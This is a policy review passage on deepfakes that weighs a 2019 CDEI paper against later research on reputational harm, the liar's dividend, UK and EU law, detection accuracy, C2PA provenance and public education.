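Experiments give some support to the idea that a fake can hurt a politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which viewers thought worse of politicians after watching fabricated videos of them, even when they realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded within a week, which would make a fake released a month before an election fairly harmless. One released the night before could still influence the vote, so Chesney and Citron were right to worry about timing.

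Political loyalty limits how many minds a fake can change. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a case study from Sudan's civil war, analysed comments under a tweet containing a recording that fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated. Most people distrusted the tweet, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% attacked the source. Some people believed the recording but explained it in a way that suited their side. Several of the Centre's interviewees had expected internet users in developing countries to be more easily fooled because of low digital literacy. The Sudanese commenters did seem poor at detecting fakes, but their politics had more influence on what they accepted.

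The Connolly video worked differently from the videos in these experiments. It could have kept her supporters at home by convincing them, for just one day, that there was no longer any point in voting. It didn't need to change their opinion of her, which is hard to do. Experiments on reputation don't measure this effect, so Rangarajan's warning is plausible for a close election but untested. The warning applies to fakes about whether, when or how to vote, and there is much less reason to believe it of political deepfakes in general.

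### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes could also help a guilty politician. Once fakes are common and the public knows it, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a fake and hope to get away with it. The paper set out this argument without using Chesney and Citron's name for it, the liar's dividend. The tactic depends only on people believing that good fakes are easy to make, so in principle it could have worked in 2019, even though good fakes were not easy to make then.

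The best test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments conducted with over 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake news or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

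The lie worked against written reports. Compared with saying nothing, it raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations in the version about uncertainty and by 0.21 in the version about opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support also rose among supporters of the other party, which the researchers had not expected.

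Falsely dismissing a story as fake mostly failed when the evidence was on video. Only one of four tests showed an effect, for blaming opponents, in an experiment just after the November 2022 elections. The liar's dividend was therefore clearest for written stories, which don't involve deepfakes, and weakest for the recordings the Centre was worried about. Schiff and colleagues also found that the lies did not reduce trust in the media, though only 23% to 33% of people trusted it to begin with, which left little room for a fall.

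These results may not last. People probably resisted the lie about video because they thought video was hard to fake, and the experiments predate tools like Veo 3 and Sora 2. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth, less than two years later. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) have since found a liar's dividend for video. Participants in their online experiment saw footage of a politician in a potential scandal, and rated the politician a better leader after a false claim that the footage was a deepfake than after an apology. But an apology admits guilt, so the experiment doesn't show that the lie works better than silence, which was the main comparison in the American study.

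People have used the tactic, but it is harder to say how often it works. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" in 2017, although experts had confirmed them. In Gabon, the claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to set off a failed coup in January 2019, as Schiff and colleagues note. The Centre's paper, published eight months later, doesn't mention the case. People can also doubt a genuine image when nobody has lied about it. In May 2026 some social media users suspected that a photograph of John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, was AI-generated because someone had hastily lightened a billboard in it. Full Fact confirmed that the event was real.

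### Recordings as evidence in court

The Centre quoted a much bolder prediction from Paul Lester, an expert on visual communication, that images "will soon not be allowed in trials as physical evidence" because they were so easy to alter digitally. He was wrong, as British and American courts still routinely admit photographs and video seven years later. When there are doubts about a recording, courts ask whoever offers it to show that it is authentic.

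Judges have had to deal both with claims that recordings might be fake and with fakes presented as real. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued in a Californian lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge refused to let Musk use his fame to avoid answering for them. In 2025 another Californian judge threw out a case because the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfaked video of a witness. Voters watching a clip on a phone lack a court's time, experts and power to punish liars. The Centre neither endorsed Lester's prediction nor gave any reason to doubt it.

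### The comparison with Photoshop

Many people feared in 1990 that Photoshop would destroy the truth, but viewers mostly adapted by trusting photographs less. The Centre said there was too little research to know whether people would also get used to deepfakes. It listed the belief that they would among its six myths, calling it "an assumption, not a fact".

The research since then mostly supports that doubt. Knowing that deepfakes exist hasn't made people good at telling which videos are fake. Vaccari and Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), which reports an experiment with 2,005 people in Britain, found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning Americans about deepfakes made them more likely to dismiss genuine political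 videos. In the study that PsyPost describes, media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

Trusting photographs less worked fairly well because people could still turn to video when it mattered. Video has no obvious substitute, so viewers who trust it less also lose some true information. Getting used to fakes was also unlikely to protect the women in pornographic ones, because most viewers already knew they were fake. But the experiments are short, and people had decades to adjust to Photoshop, so they may still adapt to deepfakes over a longer period.

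## Laws, detection, proof of origin and public education

The CDEI doubted that people would get used to deepfakes, so it considered how law, technical checks and public education could help. It was most sceptical about law. Parliament has since legislated heavily against sexual deepfakes but hardly at all against political ones. Technical checks have been invented, but relying on them has proved much harder.

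### Law on sexual deepfakes

CDEI reported three objections to new laws. The makers of deepfakes are hard to identify, and many live abroad. A broad ban could stop useful work, such as a project by the speech company Lyrebird to copy the voices of people with motor neurone disease before they lose them. Governments can abuse a power to remove falsehoods. Singapore had just given its ministers such a power, which Human Rights Watch called a "disaster for online expression".

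The Centre therefore preferred two narrower measures. It backed the government's plan for a duty of care, under which platforms would have to deal with a range of online harms, possibly including audiovisual disinformation. It also saw value in updating existing laws, and pointed out that ministers had just commissioned a review of the law on sharing sexual images without consent.

Both led to the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate deepfake without consent, and required platforms to act against such images. Ministers had dropped the planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, so most disinformation fell outside the Act.

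Making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it private also remained legal. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* traces this gap to the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, which had advised against an offence of merely making an intimate image because it thought the harm came from publication or the fear of it. Parliament changed its mind within two years, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so.

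That Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but the new offences came into force only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), says that the government acted after the Grok controversy, having already faced complaints that it was moving too slowly. People who asked Grok in early January to undress an adult were therefore not yet committing the new offence of requesting an image.

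The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, went after the tools and the platforms. Not all of it has started at once:

| Measure | Act | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate deepfake | 2023 | 31 January 2024 |
| Offence of creating or requesting one of an adult | 2025 | 6 February 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a nudification tool | 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
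| Duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Court orders making offenders delete images | 2026 | Not by August 2026 |
| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool for child abuse images | 2026 | Not by August 2026 |

Making child abuse images was already illegal, including fakes that look like photographs, so the last row is less serious than it looks. Still, it is odd that the ban on tools for faking nudes of adults started before the ban on tools for faking abuse images of children.

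Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the maximum sentence for making or supplying a nudification tool is three years in prison. The offence can cover free tools as well as paid ones, although *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), an overview by the law firm Kingsley Napley, describes it as criminalising the commercial side of the deepfake industry. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied to create fake intimate images. They don't have to prove what the developer privately intended. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use on people who hadn't consented.

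A website that advertises that it can undress women in photos is clearly covered, and an ordinary photo editor almost certainly isn't. The courts will have to settle the harder case of a general chatbot that will undress people if asked. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence began. The guidance is non-statutory and addressed to chief officers, so it can't decide such questions for a court.

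The offence extends to British people and companies acting abroad, but a foreign developer with no ties to Britain is about as hard to prosecute as the Centre expected. The 48-hour rule avoids this problem because nobody has to find the maker. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the person shown, or someone acting for them, reports the image, and the service must then remove it and any copies it identifies. Search engines have the same duty. A service can refuse if it considers that the image isn't an intimate one shared without consent, or that the person reporting it has no right to do so. A service that defies an Ofcom order to comply commits an offence, and Kingsley Napley notes that executives could face prison.

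IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of image abuse, asking why the limit is 48 hours when it could be 24 or 12. Basha also said many victims can't find where to report an image. The Act now requires an easy way to report, but a victim still has to know the image exists.

Ofcom has tried to deal with repeat uploads through hash-matching, in which a service computes a short fingerprint of each new image and compares it with those of known abusive images. In May 2026 Ofcom recommended that services use a database such as StopNCII for this, under codes it expected to take effect that autumn if Parliament approved them. Hash-matching is good at stopping copies, but it can't recognise a newly generated fake, and a nudification tool can produce a new one each time it is used.

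There is little evidence yet about how well these measures work. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures for the first half of 2026 end just as the new duties began. Ofcom's June 2026 implementation plan left those duties for a later update, although Ofcom had by then opened investigations into nearly 100 services under the older rules. AI chatbots are also due to come under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

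The European Union has similarly banned AI nudification apps. The ban, which it added to the EU's AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Under the Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make other kinds of deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art.

### The refusal to ban political deepfakes

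Britain has no equivalent rule for politics. On 30 November 2026, during a House of Lords debate on the Representation of the People Bill, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, Byline Times).

The peers argued that victims have no recourse. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the fake videos of Catherine Connolly and George Freeman. Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who said the video did not meet the test for a crime. Mortimer adds that a politician could sue for defamation, but this is expensive and the defendant is often an anonymous account. There appear to have been no prosecutions for malicious communications over political deepfakes.

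The government's reason is weaker than it seems. The offence of creating intimate deepfakes also depends on showing that an image is fake, and ministers brought it into force anyway. In most cases the person shown knows what they did or didn't do, as Freeman knew he was still a Conservative, and can give evidence in court. Unreliable detection is a much better objection to making platforms find and remove every political fake automatically, since they would have to judge millions of posts without asking anyone.

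The Centre gave a stronger argument against a ban in 2019, which is that it would be hard to write one that didn't also catch satire. A ban on all AI-made videos of politicians would outlaw the Belgian party's spoof of Donald Trump. It would still allow the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi, which misled people and wasn't a joke, because the clip involved no AI.

Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* asks for narrower action on section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it a crime to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election result. Parliament wrote the section with printed leaflets in mind, and it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement". Full Fact wants the government to confirm in guidance that it does or, if it doesn't, to amend the law, with protection for satire and parody. The Electoral Commission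 has also called for an update. Full Fact also wants campaigners to mark any material that manipulates a political figure's voice or image, or face civil penalties. The mark would name the promoter and the person and party they are acting for, and state that the content has been digitally altered.

These changes would help in some cases. Section 106 also bans false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to get somebody else elected, so a British version of the Connolly video might already be a crime. But Freeman was not standing in an election when his video appeared, so a clearer section 106 would probably not have helped him. A labelling rule would not stop someone from inventing a defection and posting it anonymously, because they would not label it.

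### Detection

The Centre wanted investment in screening technology, but warned against relying on physical signs such as blinking. Siwei Lyu, whom the Centre interviewed, had proposed the blinking test with Li and Chang in *In Ictu Oculi* (2018). They reasoned that people rarely publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut, so a network trained on published photographs would seldom produce a blink. Forgers could fix this by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data, and fakes that blinked soon appeared. The Centre called physical examination "slow and unreliable" and said large-scale screening would need regularly updated AI tools.

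Experts disagreed about whether even detection tools would be enough. Hany Farid feared that forgers would adjust their tools every time a new detection method became public. More optimistic researchers pointed to systems like FaceForensics, which was trained on half a million manipulated images and, in the Centre's account, did far better than human forensic teams. But a detector can do very well on fakes made with the methods covered in its training and still fail on fakes made with new ones.

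Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, announced a week before the Centre's paper, showed how hard it was to detect deepfakes. Over 2,000 participants trained detectors on more than 100,000 videos with paid actors. Facebook published the results in June 2020. The highest accuracy on the public test videos was about 83%, but the winning detector was 65% accurate on a hidden set that participants could not practise on.

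Chandra and colleagues (2025) later tested detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark they built from videos, sound recordings and images that people had encountered online during 2024. They measured AUC, a score for how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for sound and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors, and detectors that the researchers retrained on some of the new material, did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These results fit Farid's arms race quite well, and also Hwang's point that detectors need examples of new fakes before they can catch them.

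The British government had the same difficulty. For its own Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2024, the Home Office and its partners gave teams eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic files. According to the UK government, they received 17 submissions and chose six teams to demonstrate their ideas, four of which went on to further testing. One lesson was that data closer to real operations would have helped. A later project therefore built a smaller "gold standard" dataset for testing detectors, including those that look for child abuse material. Police can find up to a million such images on one seized phone, so even an imperfect tool for sorting them could save officers a great deal of work.

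In February 2026 the UK government announced a framework for testing detection tools against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, which it planned to use to set expectations for industry. It had just funded another challenge, a four-day event hosted by Microsoft, where more than 350 participants had to tell real, fake and partly altered material apart. Two weeks later the government said the framework had launched but its results were still to come. It has published the purpose of the tests but not how well any named product performed, so a bank or newspaper can't yet use the framework to compare detectors.

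Screening social media is harder than examining one suspicious file, because very few posts are deepfakes. Suppose 300 of three million posts are deepfakes. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts would find 270 deepfakes and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged posts would be a deepfake.

The Electoral Commission is developing a system meant to flag election deepfakes within three hours. Its pilot in May 2026 produced only 147 flags, few enough for staff to check by hand. That makes the system usable, but the number of flags doesn't measure how many fakes it missed. Three hours would be quick enough for a fake released the day before a vote, but less useful for one that appears on polling day and tells people to stay at home.

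Platforms also have to decide what to do with a fake once they find it. CDEI noted that Facebook had refused to remove doctored clips of Pelosi and Mark Zuckerberg, on the grounds that they didn't break its rules.

### Provenance

Another approach is to prove that a recording is genuine. The Centre described software from the American start-up Truepic that recorded details such as location when someone took a picture, and stored them in encrypted form on the company's servers. An inspector could then open a verification page and compare the original with the copy in circulation.

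In 2021 Truepic, Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for doing this without one company's servers. The record, called a manifest, normally travels inside the file. When a camera takes a picture x, it computes a hash H(x), a short number that changes if the picture changes. It puts the hash in a manifest m along with details such as the time and the device, and signs m with a secret key:

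s = Sign(secret key, m).

Anyone can use the matching public key to check that s belongs to m, and compute the hash of the picture they received. If somebody has altered the picture to x′, H(x′) ≠ H(x) and the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed manifest that lists the changes and links to the old one. AI generators can also sign their output, with a note that it is synthetic.

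A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real, because someone can point a camera at a screen. Signing can also go wrong. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

CDEI, following Chesney and Citron, worried that schemes for proving a picture's origin might work only if nearly every phone and laptop used them. If only a few devices sign their pictures, a missing signature isn't evidence that a picture is fake. Device makers have made some progress, and Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photograph its camera app takes. But platforms have turned out to be the bigger weakness, because they often remove the signed record of origin when someone uploads a file, or keep it and don't show it.

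In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight social media services. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, audited just over 500 AI-generated posts on major platforms that year and found that the platforms had labelled only about 30% of them. Several of the companies had publicly promised to label such content, so the problem isn't only technical. In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester asked ministers to press other countries for common provenance standards (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes*, 2026). Common standards already exist, though, and the audits suggest that governments would do more good by pressing platforms to display the records.

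The Centre's other worry was anonymity. A record of who filmed something, and where, could expose a member of a persecuted minority who films police abuse. C2PA's designers took this seriously, and the standard doesn't require the user's name. The signature can identify just the maker of the device or software. Google went further with the Pixel 10, which signs each photograph with a different key so that nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to the same phone. But users can still attach their name or location, sometimes without thinking, and if signed pictures become the norm, people may distrust witnesses who remove the record for their own safety. Audits of labels don't test for any of this, so there is much better evidence about the Centre's worry over adoption than about anonymity.

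### Public education and research

The Centre wanted education to teach "evergreen" methods that would still work years later, but admitted that nobody knew whether lessons helped people in everyday life. It also asked for research on how deepfakes affected the British public and which groups were most susceptible.

The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 survey of British adults answered part of that request. About 90% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Half had seen one of a celebrity and about a third had seen one of a politician, but on average only 15% said they had come across harmful kinds, such as pornography and scams. Women were more likely than men to be afraid of deepfakes, and most people weren't confident that they could spot one. The survey is good evidence about fear and awareness, but it couldn't show who is easily fooled, since people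 can't report fakes they mistook for real.

Experiments suggest that the lack of confidence is justified. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56%. The margin of error included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Help such as training with feedback or support from an AI detector raised the average to about 65%. Many of these experiments used fakes made with older tools, so people may well do worse with current fakes.

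Training can work quickly when it covers specific flaws. Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of instruction on the mistakes in computer-generated faces, such as strange hair or the wrong number of teeth. Ordinary participants identified 31% of the fake faces without training and 51% with it. This is a real improvement, but only from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The Centre warned against this kind of lesson, and newer models are better at generating the right number of teeth.

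The Centre advised checking how reliable the source is and looking for other versions of the footage. Teachers call a similar habit lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about it. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six lessons in it with 499 American high school students, who became better at judging online sources than students who had their usual classes. The lessons weren't specifically about deepfakes, but they don't depend on spotting flaws in a video, so they should still be useful as fakes improve.

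Labelling deepfakes only partly solves the problem. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) of the University of Bristol showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and told some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even some participants who believed the warning used the false confession when judging whether the person was guilty. Some harm would therefore remain even if a platform labelled every deepfake correctly, and removing a harmful fake before people see it would do more for the person shown.
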